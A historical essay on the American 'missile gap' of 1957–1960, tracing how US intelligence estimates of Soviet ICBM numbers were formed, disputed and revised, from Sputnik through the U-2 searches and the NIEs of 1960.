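The R-7 made its first successful long flight on 21 August 1957, travelling about 3,500 nautical miles (6,500 kilometres) from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula. The Soviet news agency, TASS, announced the test a few days later, and a second test followed on 7 September. On 4 October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Sputnik was a 22-inch aluminium sphere with a radio transmitter, and weighed about 180 pounds. A second satellite, reportedly six times as heavy, followed on 3 November.

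Ryan and Keeley show in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the government had received repeated warnings before Sputnik, though many Americans took the launch as proof that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in science and that the CIA had failed to notice. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an aide to Allen Dulles, advised that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years, and that the two countries were about equally able to launch one. In December 1955 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have a simple satellite in orbit by 1958. A month later CIA scientists told the Defense Department that an all-out Soviet effort might succeed as early as late 1956. In March 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would be capable of a launch that year, and expected it to make a major effort to be first.

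Ryan and Keeley published their article in the CIA's journal, and the agency has an obvious interest in its own reputation, but the documents support their account. The March estimate gave the right year for the launch seven months in advance. Nobody in Washington knew the day. Ryan and Keeley distinguish tactical warning, which would have given the day, from strategic warning that an event is coming.

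Officials had also warned about the effect on public opinion. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's assistants, called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower did not see it as a race. He wanted a scientific satellite, separate from the military missile programme, that would help establish every country's right to fly satellites over others' territory. In 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which had two stages still to be developed, over an Army proposal that used an existing rocket and might have been ready a year earlier. The public surprise of October 1957 therefore owed more to this choice, and to the secrecy of the warnings, than to any mistake by the analysts.

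On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few believed him. Andrew Goodpaster, his staff secretary, recalled much later that the president was concerned about what the satellite revealed of the Soviet ability to attack with long-range missiles, not about the satellite itself. The analysts now had to assess that ability.

Analysts estimated the thrust of the Soviet rockets from the weight of the satellites. They calculated that putting the first satellite, which weighed 185 pounds, into orbit required a first stage with at least 100 tons of thrust and a second stage with about 35. As a missile, a rocket of that size could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second satellite required either a third stage or about twice as much thrust in the first stage. With the more powerful first stage, a missile could carry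 the same warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles, far enough to reach every important target in the United States from well inside Soviet territory.

The calculation showed that Soviet engineers had solved propulsion, the part of an ICBM that the satellite launches tested best. The analysts knew that it proved less about the rest of the missile. A satellite can tolerate errors in its orbit that would make a missile useless, and Sputnik did not have to survive reentry into the atmosphere. The launches also gave no information about the factories and launching sites on which the size of a missile force would depend.

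### The estimates of November and December 1957

The agencies changed their date for the first Soviet ICBMs in two steps. The first came on 12 November 1957, when the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* tentatively moved the date from 1960–61 to 1959, "or possibly even earlier". The agencies assumed that the Soviets would give testing top priority for about two years after the August flight.

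A month later the agencies finished a special estimate on the ICBM alone, SNIE 11-10-57, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They wrote that Soviet ICBM development had an extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis, meaning at the greatest possible speed. They now expected the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviet Union could probably have 100 about a year after that, and 500 "about two or at most three years" after the first ten.

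The new starting date came from an assumed schedule of test flights. The agencies thought the Soviet Union would need 20 to 50 flights and could work up to three or four a month. Twenty flights at four a month take five months, and fifty at three a month take nearly seventeen. From January 1958, that gives June 1958 to May 1959, almost exactly the period in the estimate. By mid-December 1957, American intelligence had detected four launches from Tyuratam in four months, two of which had carried satellites.

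The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff doubted that the missile tests had started, believing that the flights of August and September had mainly been rehearsals for the satellites. He was wrong about the purpose of the flights, but his forecast of a first missile force in about mid-1959 was closer to the actual date.

Historians give different dates for the 500 missiles, partly because the agencies counted from the appearance of the first ten, and that date was also uncertain. If the first ten had appeared in mid-1958, the Soviet Union could have had 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961. If they had appeared in mid-1959, it could have had 500 between mid-1961 and mid-1962.

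| Account | Date for 500 Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 |
| Howard Stoertz, CIA review of 1968 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| Garthoff | mid-1961 |
| Kaplan | end of 1962, or end of 1961 in a crash programme |

Stoertz's dates add two years to the date of the first force and leave out the possible third year. Garthoff's date is the middle of the range. Kaplan's date, the end of 1962, is after that range. He attributes the forecast to the estimate of 12 November, but its sections on missiles, bombers and strategic attack contain no figure of 500 ICBMs. His date may come from the table in the March annex, which it matches.

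### An arbitrary number

In the CIA's December estimate, the agencies worked through a programme of 500 missiles to see whether the Soviet economy could support it. They were unusually candid about the figures for the programme, which they explained they had "selected arbitrarily". They had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such a programme. The figure of 500 was therefore an estimate of Soviet capability, not of how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted.

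But the conclusions made the figure of 500 missiles look more like a prediction. The agencies wrote there that the Soviet Union would seek "a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible", and a footnote on the same page defined a "substantial operational capability" as 500 ICBMs with trained units at completed sites. Together, the two passages implied that the Soviet Union would try to get 500 missiles as fast as it could.

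Busy officials were especially likely to read it that way. The CIA distributed the conclusions separately, as a paper of a few pages, after the intelligence chiefs approved them on 10 December. The chiefs approved the longer discussion on 17 December. The short version included the word "arbitrarily" in its footnote, but the statement that there was no evidence of a Soviet plan for 500 missiles appeared only in the discussion.

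The interval of two to three years also depended on the choice of 500 missiles, because the agencies assumed factories large enough for a programme of that size. They supposed that output would start at six or seven missiles a month and take 10 to 14 months to reach 40 a month, a rate they picked to suit the programme. They also allowed for missiles used in training and testing, so the factories might have to make more than 700 before 500 reached their sites. If output rises steadily for a year and then stays at 40 a month, the factories make the 700th missile after about 23 months. If it levels off at 20 a month, they need more than three years.

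The forecast also had twice as many missiles as launchers. The agencies imagined 50 launching sites, each with ten missiles and five launchers. In the version with fixed sites, each launcher had one missile ready and another in storage, so the first salvo would have been 250 missiles.

The agencies estimated the cost of several ways of basing the missile force. A rail system would cost about $2.5 billion and use 50 trains of 110 to 120 cars. Each train would carry ten missiles, along with crews and supplies for a month or two. Underground sites able to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion would cost about $3.5 billion, and lightly protected sites above ground about $2.2 billion. The agencies judged that the Soviet economy could afford any of these. They did not know which factories, if any, were making ICBMs, and had no direct evidence of a launching site other than the test range.

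The agencies expected only about half of the missiles launched to work, and half of the working ones to land within five nautical miles (nine kilometres) of the target. About one missile in four would therefore come that close. In the earlier hypothetical case of 50 SAC bases, if a hit within that distance destroyed a base, the forecast's 100 missiles, aimed two to a base, would leave about 28 bases and a damaged deterrent. Its 500 missiles, ten to a base, would leave about three bases and almost no deterrent.

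According to Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird, the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The missile gap came from comparing these numbers with the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. No agency recorded a dissent from the figures of 100 and 500, not even the Army, which had opposed the bomber forecast that January.

### Did the 500 come from the bomber forecast?

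Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 missiles came from the Air Force's earlier forecast of 500 Soviet bombers. When those bombers failed to appear, he says, Air Force intelligence "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'". On this account, nobody had to reconsider what Soviet leaders wanted.

The documents of 1957 make it unlikely that the agencies directly replaced bombers with missiles in their forecasts. The March annex already included a force of 1,000 ICBMs, built over the six years from 1960 to 1965. At a steady rate, the force would pass 500 at about the end of 1962. The agencies wrote the annex seven months before Sputnik, when they still forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears, so its missiles could not have been replacements for bombers they had given up on.

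The Air Force was still forecasting Soviet bombers as well as missiles that autumn. In a footnote to the CIA's November estimate, the head of Air Force intelligence argued that the Soviet Union would have more bombers than the other agencies projected, because it would consider a large bomber force essential while it worked on missiles and other new weapons.

Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist on the staff of the Office of National Estimates during the missile gap, gave a different explanation. His November 1968 review of the episode for the CIA was later filed with the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He called the December 1957 forecast the greatest overestimate of the series and attributed the overestimates chiefly to a lack of evidence. American intelligence could follow test flights, but could not observe missile production or search the vast areas where the Soviet Union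 might be building launch sites. The United States also had too little experience with its own ICBMs to judge how hard such missiles would be to deploy.

Stoertz adds that the estimators would have preferred not to give numbers, but gave them because the threat was important and defence planners needed them. Sherman Kent had written much the same in a draft briefing note of February 1961, explaining that his office could have waited for better evidence if the weapon had mattered less. This fits the wording of the 1957 estimate, in which the agencies gave a large round number and admitted that they had chosen it. However, Stoertz had worked on the estimates and had some reason to emphasise missing evidence over bad judgment.

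Stoertz's review does support part of Kaplan's case. Among the influences on the estimators, Stoertz lists the Soviet cutback in intercontinental bombers, "presumably in favor of missiles". He also says they considered how many American targets the Soviet Union could threaten and how much it would value ICBMs. The Air Force had used that kind of reasoning about Soviet needs to support its bomber figures. Kaplan reports that in 1958 the Air Force estimated missile production from factory floor space and a learning curve, as it had for the Bison, and got a result that agreed with the existing forecast.

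The two forecasts were most likely similar in size because the analysts who made them held the same belief about Soviet aims. They thought Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy America's nuclear forces as soon as possible, so they expected the Soviet Union to build a large force of whatever weapon could do it. Kaplan is right that this belief outlived the bomber gap, but it could have led to both forecasts without anyone copying the number 500.

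In August 1958 the agencies replaced the December 1957 forecast with a new estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (Office of the Historian). Stoertz writes that over the next two years the agencies moved away from the earliest dates, but meant to do so only gradually.

### The Gaither report

A group of private citizens had meanwhile reached an equally alarming view. In the spring of 1957 Eisenhower had asked for advice on a costly proposal to build shelters against nuclear attack. The job went to a panel under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board of trustees. Its members widened the question to whether the United States could deter an attack, a problem RAND had been studying since 1951. Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, helped write their report.

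The Gaither panel presented its report to Eisenhower and the National Security Council on 7 November 1957, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik. It warned that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959, and that under existing plans Strategic Air Command (SAC) would be almost completely vulnerable to them. It urged the government to disperse SAC's bombers, keep more of them on alert and get better warning of missiles. It also recommended increasing the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600. These and other military measures would cost about $19 billion over five years, and fallout shelters another $25 billion. The defence budget was then about $40 billion a year.

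Kaplan writes that the panel's members could not have known how little evidence there was behind the missile estimates. This is a fair defence, but the panel finished five weeks before the agencies issued the most notorious of those estimates, the forecast of 500. RAND had already concluded that a modest number of missiles could destroy bombers on unprotected bases, so the panel could make its argument without a number that high. It did need an early date, and the agencies tentatively adopted 1959 five days after the panel finished.

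Eisenhower thought the panel had exaggerated the danger and turned down most of the spending it proposed. He also kept the report secret. On 20 December the *Washington Post* published reporter Chalmers Roberts's account of it, which described a country in the gravest danger of its history. Senator Symington and others demanded the full text. Eisenhower refused, saying that a president needed confidential advice, and the government did not release the report until 1973.

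After Sputnik, Eisenhower had assured the country that its defences were sound. The leak changed the public argument by revealing that his own advisers had told him otherwise. Readers could not examine the evidence because the report and the intelligence estimates were secret. Eisenhower refused to publish the report, which made it easier to believe that the full text was worse than the newspaper's summary.

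### The missile the Soviet Union had

The R-7 was much bigger than American analysts supposed. When Soviet leaders ordered it in the early 1950s, their designers expected a thermonuclear warhead to be very heavy, so Sergei Korolev's design bureau planned for a load of more than five tons. The Americans assumed a warhead of less than one ton, and in March 1957 they estimated that a Soviet ICBM would weigh 300,000 pounds (136 tonnes). A fuelled R-7 weighed about 280 tonnes. It had a central rocket with four boosters strapped around it, and all five fired at lift-off with a combined thrust of about 400 tons.

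This made the R-7 an excellent space rocket. It could lift a heavy satellite with little modification, and with an added upper stage it put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961. Rockets descended from it were still carrying crews into space more than sixty years later. A rocket's huge size and hours of preparation matter little in a space programme, because the launch crew chooses the day.

The R-7 had serious faults as a weapon. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils at −183 °C, so crews could not store the oxygen in the rocket. They had to fill the tanks shortly before launch and keep topping them up. Preparing a missile took many hours, and an attack before launch would probably destroy it on the pad.

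The launch pads were an even greater obstacle. Steel arms held the R-7 above an enormous concrete pit that carried away the flames. Each site also needed a railway, a supply of liquid oxygen and, for the early version, radio stations on either side of the flight path to guide the missile. Nobody could bury or hide such an installation. The 50 trains that the American agencies had imagined, each carrying ten ICBMs between sidings, would have been useless for the R-7.

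The first version of the R-7 had a range of about 8,000 kilometres, or 4,300 nautical miles, which was too short to reach much of the United States from Tyuratam. The Soviet Union therefore built its military pads at Plesetsk, in the far north of European Russia. The chief of Army intelligence had come close to predicting the range. In a dissent to the December estimate, he wrote that the first Soviet ICBM would have a range of at least 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles and that a longer-range version would follow, which proved correct. But he based this prediction partly on the assumption that the Soviet Union would want to keep its missile small and movable, and the R-7 was neither small nor movable.

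The warhead was also a problem, because the dummies flown in August and September 1957 broke up on re-entry and Korolev's engineers had to redesign them. Meanwhile, he used two of the rockets to launch satellites. The second Sputnik went up partly because the missile was not ready for its next test, though in Washington the launch looked like further proof of a rapid advance. In December the American agencies judged, from experience with their own missiles, that re-entry was unlikely to delay the Soviet programme.

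According to the CIA review by Stoertz, American intelligence concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided some time in 1958 to deploy only a small number of these first missiles and concentrate on a second generation. Its main missile was the R-16, designed by Mikhail Yangel's bureau, which used propellants that could stay in the tanks for days. It weighed about 140 tonnes, close to what the Americans had guessed for the R-7. The first R-16 exploded on its pad in October 1960 and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the missile forces. The missile entered service about a year later.

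Stoertz admits that the test flights had given little hint of this problem. Radar and radio interception showed that the rocket was powerful and usually worked, but not how much concrete it needed or what Soviet leaders thought of the cost. As with the Bison, the Soviet Union chose to make only a few of a first model that could threaten the United States only with difficulty, and waited for something better. Both times, American forecasters had assumed that it would mass-produce the first model.

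Historians count either two or four R-7 launchers in service, and both figures can be right, depending on the date. The first pad at Plesetsk was ready around the beginning of 1960, and a second followed that year. Two more came into use in 1961, making the four that Garthoff counts for the middle of that year. Tyuratam also had two pads by then, mainly for tests and space flights. Soviet crews could have fired missiles from them in a war, so a generous count would include them, for a total of six.

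The forecast was far too high whichever count is used. In December 1957, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have at least 100 ICBMs by mid-1960, and perhaps 500. By then it had one or two launch pads at Plesetsk. If a single working pad counts as a start, the agencies' December date for the first missiles was wrong by about a year, and their tentative November date was wrong by only a few months. They made a much larger mistake about how fast the force would grow afterwards, and they had no evidence about that rate in either month.

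### Khrushchev's claims

The TASS announcement of August 1957 was essentially true, and the American agencies had expected it to be. They noted in the December estimate that such Soviet statements had generally reflected "actual performance or assured capability". Khrushchev could therefore expect Washington to take his next announcements seriously.

Khrushchev soon began to exaggerate. In January 1959 he told a Communist Party congress that the Soviet Union had organised serial production of ICBMs, when it had none in service. That November he told journalists that a factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but he did not give their range. The number may have had some basis, because the Soviet Union was making many medium-range missiles, but his listeners thought of missiles that could reach America. On other occasions he boasted that Soviet factories were producing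 missiles like sausages.

Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled asking his father how he could say this when the country had so few missiles. Khrushchev answered that the number did not matter as long as the Americans believed in Soviet strength, because then they would not attack. In his memoirs he conceded that the R-7 had been only a symbolic threat to the United States. He had reason to fear SAC, which had well over a thousand bombers, many of them within reach of Soviet cities.

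Khrushchev gave deterrence as his reason for exaggerating Soviet missile strength, but the claims also helped him in other ways. From November 1958 he was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, and apparent superiority in missiles gave his demands more weight. It also helped him argue at home for cutting the army. His stated reason is still plausible, since a country with very few missiles gains more from exaggerating their number than a country with many.

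The agencies issued the forecast of 500 more than a year before Khrushchev announced serial production, and by their own account they had picked the number themselves, so his deception did not create it. His claims probably made the forecast harder to abandon, because an analyst who doubted it now had to explain why the Soviet leader was describing production lines that nobody could find. Stoertz lists Khrushchev's public statements and his private conversations with American officials among the reasons the estimators felt that Soviet competition was intensifying.

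Khrushchev also told the truth often enough to confuse the agencies. In 1957 he said that missiles would make bombers much less important. In their November estimate, the agencies wondered whether he was covering up problems with the Bison or trying to make America's bombers seem less formidable. They found the statements hard to dismiss because he had made them to Soviet readers too. The Soviet Union did intend to rely on missiles, though in 1958 it decided to deploy only a few of its first model.

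## The dispute over missing missiles, 1958–1960

In December 1957, the American agencies forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs, assuming that the Soviet Union would first make 20 to 50 test flights, at up to three or four a month. The flights soon fell far behind that schedule, and for more than two years the agencies argued about what the shortfall meant.

### How Americans watched the tests

The American radars in Turkey faced the Soviet launching ranges. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016), a history of British intelligence on Soviet bombers and missiles, describes another American station, in the Aleutian Islands. The islands stretch from Alaska almost to Kamchatka, where the R-7 flights ended. When a radar records a missile's position many times during a flight, analysts can work out the missile's range from its speed and path.

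Americans also intercepted telemetry, the measurements that a test missile radios to its engineers. Acceleration is one of the most useful. A missile gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust accelerates it more. If the thrust stays constant and the acceleration triples between ignition and cut-off, the missile has lost two-thirds of its weight, nearly all of it fuel. According to Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird, the CIA's scientists used such data to estimate the size, weight, fuel load and accuracy of missiles that no American had seen. Herbert Scoville ran their division, and Sidney Graybeal was his missile specialist.

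In his draft briefing note of February 1961, filed with the CIA review of the missile gap, Sherman Kent was confident that American intelligence had detected "virtually all" successful Soviet ICBM and space launches and knew something about the failures. He wrote that the analysts were on "very different ground" with missile production and deployment.

### A pause in the tests

By August 1958 the CIA had counted six ICBM test flights in the year since the first success, and believed that four had reached the target area. At three a month, the Soviets would have made about 20 test flights in the first seven months of 1958 alone. They had not fired an ICBM for some time, although by that summer they had tested a dozen medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The pause lasted into 1959. Test firings increased from early that year, according to the State Department's 1960 *National Intelligence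 Estimate* of Soviet missiles and spacecraft.

According to Garthoff, the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the pause meant that Soviet engineers had run into problems they had not yet solved, while the Air Force thought that no problems remained and that the Soviet Union was already deploying the missile rapidly.

The pause alone fits either explanation, since engineers stop test flights both when they have to redesign something and when they have finished. The number of earlier flights was a better guide, because six was less than a third of the minimum that the agencies themselves had assumed. The Air Force could be right only if the Soviets had perfected an ICBM in six flights or had made many more that Americans had failed to detect.

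The increase in firings in 1959 also favoured the CIA's reading, because a country that has finished developing a missile has less reason to step up testing. Some of the new firings could have been practice for missile crews, but in August 1960 the agencies still could not identify any training of ICBM troops. Korolev's bureau did have technical trouble, including warheads that broke up on re-entry. During the pause it also launched several R-7s at the Moon, beginning in September 1958. Three of these launches failed before Luna 1 flew past the Moon in January 1959.

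The CIA did not lower its forecast in 1958, although it suspected that the Soviets were in trouble. Kaplan explains that its analysts did not know how long to wait for the missing tests before concluding that there would be none. Garthoff writes that analysts became confident about what the pause in testing meant only in 1961, when they had other evidence that the Soviet missile force was small.

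### The Lanphier affair

Some Air Force intelligence officers believed that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. According to Kaplan, they also feared that a lower count would eventually lead to a lower estimate of Soviet missile production, which would weaken the case for the Air Force's own missiles. A rumour spread that the Soviets were running far more tests than the CIA reported, and that officials were keeping the evidence from Allen Dulles.

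The rumour reached Senator Symington through Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel who had been his executive assistant when Symington was secretary of the Air Force. Lanphier now worked for the president of Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM and would probably sell more missiles if the Soviet force was large.

Dulles briefed Symington at CIA headquarters in late July 1958, and his figures were so different from Lanphier's that Symington asked for another meeting. Symington brought Lanphier to that meeting, on 6 August. Lanphier told Dulles that his own staff was misleading him and that the Soviets had conducted many more than six ICBM tests. Dulles and Howard Stoertz, who was taking notes, said they had heard nothing of the kind but would look into it.

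Dulles gave the job to Earl McFarland, an Air Force colonel who chaired the Guided Missiles Intelligence Committee, a group of specialists from all the agencies. The committee searched for about two weeks and found no additional ICBM tests. It suggested that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles along with the ICBM tests, an easy mistake because the radar in Turkey covered both test ranges. A dozen shorter-range tests plus the six ICBM flights would have made 18, close to the 20 that Lanphier thought necessary. McFarland reported the result to Symington and Lanphier in mid-August, and the count stayed at six.

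Lanphier's next objection deserved more attention than his rumour. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was ready and reliable. The Soviets would then have to move the missiles to their bases and build launching sites and command centres. They had made only six tests by August 1958, so they could not have 100 ICBMs in service by 1959 or 1960, let alone 500 by 1961 or 1962.

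Lanphier was right that the test count and the forecast could not both be correct, but he wrongly rejected the test count. It came from radar and radio interception, which worked well, while the agencies had picked the forecast's figure of 500 arbitrarily. By Convair's rule, the Soviets would have begun to deploy the missile in numbers only after 20 tests, which at six a year they would not have reached until about the end of 1960. The tests therefore implied a very small Soviet force in 1961.

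The rule was not strict, because a government in a hurry can deploy a missile before it has finished testing it. The Soviets sped up their tests in 1959 and had their first military launch pad ready around the beginning of 1960, sooner than expected under the rule. But a few early missiles would not have made the forecast correct, because to reach 500 on time, the Soviets would have had to begin mass-producing a missile that had flown six times.

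Symington accepted Lanphier's version. On 29 August he gave Eisenhower a letter warning that the intelligence agencies were wrong and were misleading the president. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that top agency officials knew. He was thinking of the U-2 and the radar in Turkey, and he could not tell Symington about either.

Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly came to accept half of Lanphier's argument, that the forecast did not fit the tests. As in the dispute over bombers, they had no better forecast to replace it.

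### From missiles to launchers

The agencies delayed the next annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces while analysts searched the evidence again for signs of more tests or of missile sites. They found none. The estimate, NIE 11-8-59, came out on 9 February 1960, two months late, and the CIA has since released it as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). It differed from the December 1957 forecast in two ways.

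The agencies now gave separate figures for missiles in the Soviet inventory and missiles on launchers. American engineers had learned from their own ICBMs how much each launcher required, including fuel storage, guidance stations, test equipment and crew housing. A factory could turn out missiles faster than builders could finish sites for them. The agencies assumed that the Soviets would provide launchers for about three-quarters of their missiles, since roughly a quarter would be out of order at any time.

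The new way of counting made the forecast look lower than it was. The December 1957 forecast was for 500 missiles and 250 launchers by mid-1962 at the latest. In February 1960 the agencies forecast 250 to 350 missiles on launchers for mid-1962. They no longer allowed for an earlier date, but the first salvo they thought the Soviets could fire in 1962 was at least as large as before.

The agencies also changed the kind of forecast they made. The figure of 500 had been an estimate of what the Soviet Union could field, but according to Stoertz, the February 1960 paper contained the first estimate of how the Soviet force would probably grow. The agencies admitted that they had no direct intelligence on Soviet plans.

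### How the agencies arrived at 140 to 200

American estimators first calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need in mid-1961 to be highly confident of severely damaging SAC's bases, command centres and unprotected missile sites. Because they were unsure how good the Soviet ICBM was, they did the calculation for a "best" and a "worst" missile. They assumed that in January 1960 half of the best missiles would land within three nautical miles of the target and 75 per cent would fly properly. For the worst missile, the figures were five nautical miles and 55 per cent. They expected both missiles to improve with time.

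The Soviets would need 225 of the best missiles on launchers, or 470 of the worst. To attack protected missile sites and naval bases as well, they would need 480 of the best or 1,340 of the worst. The agencies did not believe the Soviets were aiming for 480. A force of that size by mid-1961 would require a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one.

They then estimated what a less extreme programme could produce. They assumed that one large assembly plant was already working and would build up to 15 missiles a month, while construction crews would build up to nine launchers a month. This gave 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 a year later. A second plant, starting six to nine months after the first, would raise the mid-1961 figure to 200. The forecast of "on the order of" 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 therefore ranged from the result for one plant to the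 result for two.

The Soviets would have had to finish almost nine launchers a month to get from 35 to 140 in a year, and almost 14 a month to reach 200. Reaching 200 would also have required as many as 100 under construction at once in late 1960. The agencies did not allow for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, though they noted that such delays were usual in programmes of this kind.

The agencies also based their starting point on an assumption, made "for planning purposes", that the Soviets had reached an initial operational capability, with about ten missiles, by 1 January 1960. They did not know what an operational site would look like, but thought the Soviet ICBM might travel by train and fire from "little more than a concrete slab on a special spur track". The missile, the R-7, needed a huge concrete pit, so analysts searching photographs for a slab beside a railway were looking for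 the wrong kind of site.

Finally, the agencies compared the result with Soviet needs. They estimated that in mid-1961, 140 missiles would give the Soviets an 85 per cent chance of severely damaging SAC's air bases if the missiles were good and 55 per cent if they were poor. For 200 missiles, the figures were 95 and 70 per cent. The agencies judged that either force would satisfy Soviet leaders. The bomber forecast had also relied on assumed output matching assumed Soviet needs.

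### The Air Force dissents

Army and Navy intelligence thought the true figure for mid-1961 was near the bottom of the range. The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force thought it was near the top, because they expected Soviet leaders to consider a larger force worth the extra effort.

The Air Force added a long dissent about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority", enough to force their will on the United States by threat or to destroy it as a world power. He did not believe they would settle for deterring the United States and being able to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming. He forecast 185 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1961, 385 in mid-1962 and 640 in mid-1963.

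His figure for 1961 was within the range the other agencies had accepted. The disagreement over numbers began with 1962 and came from his view of what the Soviets wanted, not from evidence the other agencies lacked. He pointed out that all the agencies thought the Soviets had the skill and industry to build his larger force, but that supported an estimate of what the Soviets could build, not of what they would probably build.

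### The search along the railways

American intelligence could have settled the argument by finding the launch sites, or by searching thoroughly enough to show that there were none. On 25 August 1959 Dulles's panel of expert advisers told him that only U-2 photography could reliably find Soviet missile sites. In the CIA's *Annex to the Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel* (1959), the panel asked for early flights over the railways of the Polar Urals, where it thought the Soviets had most likely built a first operational site. The actual site, Plesetsk, was more than 1,000 kilometres to the south-west.

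The search had to follow the railways because the agencies had concluded that only trains could move and supply such a large missile. Another paper, the CIA's *Utilization of Aerial Reconnaissance to Determine the Status of the Soviet ICBM*, ranked six regions by how likely Soviet planners were to choose them. The CIA reasoned that the planners would want sites as close to American targets as climate, terrain and supply allowed. The top five regions all had good rail service. This reasoning was sound, and Plesetsk does lie on a railway, but the Soviet Union had about 122,000 kilometres of line to search.

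U-2 flights were also rare. Bird and Bird write that Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because of Soviet protests and the hope of an arms control agreement. He allowed them again as pressure for an answer grew. Francis Gary Powers flew the last one on 1 May 1960, on a route that would have taken him over Plesetsk. A Soviet missile brought the plane down near Sverdlovsk.

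Ten weeks later, the CIA's *Visual-TALENT Coverage of the USSR in Relation to Soviet ICBM Deployment* (1960) calculated how much of the country Americans had seen since January 1959. TALENT was a code word for photographs from the U-2. CIA analysts multiplied the length of the strips photographed on four flights by a usable width of 57 miles (92 kilometres), then reduced the result for cloud cover. They also excluded the 45 per cent of the country where permafrost, mountains, swamps or towns made early missile sites unlikely.

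| Area or railway | Share with usable U-2 photographs, January 1959–June 1960 |
|---|---|
| All Soviet territory | 7.5% |
| Land suitable for ICBM sites | 13.6% |
| Eight priority search areas | 3.6% |
| All railway lines | 11.5% |
| Railway lines in the priority areas | 8.5% |

Coverage was worst where the agencies most expected to find missiles. Only about a ninth of the photographed territory was in the eight priority areas, and five of those areas had no usable photographs. Western travellers filled few of the gaps. They had ridden on about a third of the railway network, but trees, darkness, bad weather, the speed of the trains and harassment by Soviet security men limited what they could see. The analysts estimated that travellers had made useful observations along about 7 per cent of the network.

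The analysts concluded that the failure to positively identify a site was "not surprising", because most of the likely areas had not yet been seen and the Soviets probably had few sites so early in the programme.

Other analysts checked the places that the Air Force already suspected. In January 1960 Dulles had McFarland set up a small group from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. An NSA analyst who worked on the problem described the group some twenty years later in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. The group reviewed the Air Force's evidence, and in April its chairman, an Army officer, reported to Dulles that Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. Two months earlier, the agencies had forecast 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of the year.

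Plesetsk had a working pad by then, so the group was off by one or two launchers, compared with more than 30 for the official estimate.

Dulles's officials then set up a permanent Deployment Working Group, chaired by an Air Force officer. By the NSA analyst's account, it met almost daily in the late summer and early autumn and reviewed evidence on about six suspected sites a day. He remembered finishing the first report just before the presidential election in November. The Guided Missiles and Astronautics Intelligence Committee's *Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment* (1960), a report by the same group, is dated 1 September, so he may have misremembered, or the group may have issued more than one version.

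### Three forecasts in August 1960

The agencies finished their next estimate, NIE 11-8-60, on 1 August. The State Department published the text as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. After an extensive re-examination of the evidence, the agencies thought the Soviets had probably begun series production of ICBMs in early 1959, but did not know the rate. They could not identify any training of ICBM troops or any operational launching site apart from the test range. They still kept 1 January 1960 as the date of the first ten missiles.

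They also lost confidence in the calculation of Soviet needs. They wrote that its results varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable basis for estimating how many missiles the Soviets wanted. The calculation had been one of the main supports for the February forecast, yet the CIA's figures hardly changed. Its new forecasts for mid-1961 and mid-1963 were both within the February ranges.

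The agencies now described three possible Soviet programmes instead of one range. Dulles thought programme A most likely, the Air Force chose the larger programme B, and the Army and Navy chose the smaller programme C. The State Department and the Joint Staff expected something between A and B. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the figures for mid-1961. All figures in the following table are for launchers or for missiles on launchers.

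| Estimate and agency | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, agreed range | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA (A) | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, State Department and Joint Staff | – | nearer 200 than 150 | – | 400–700 |
| August 1960, Air Force (B) | 35 | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy (C) | a few | 50 | 125 | 200 |
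| Actual Soviet force | 1 or 2 | 4 | a few dozen at most | 105–120 (October) |

The last figure comes from a later NIE, published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, and excludes about 15 launchers at Tyuratam. Kaplan dates the Army and Navy figures of 50, 125 and 200 to February 1960, but they probably belong to August, because they match programme C and do not appear in the text of the February estimate.

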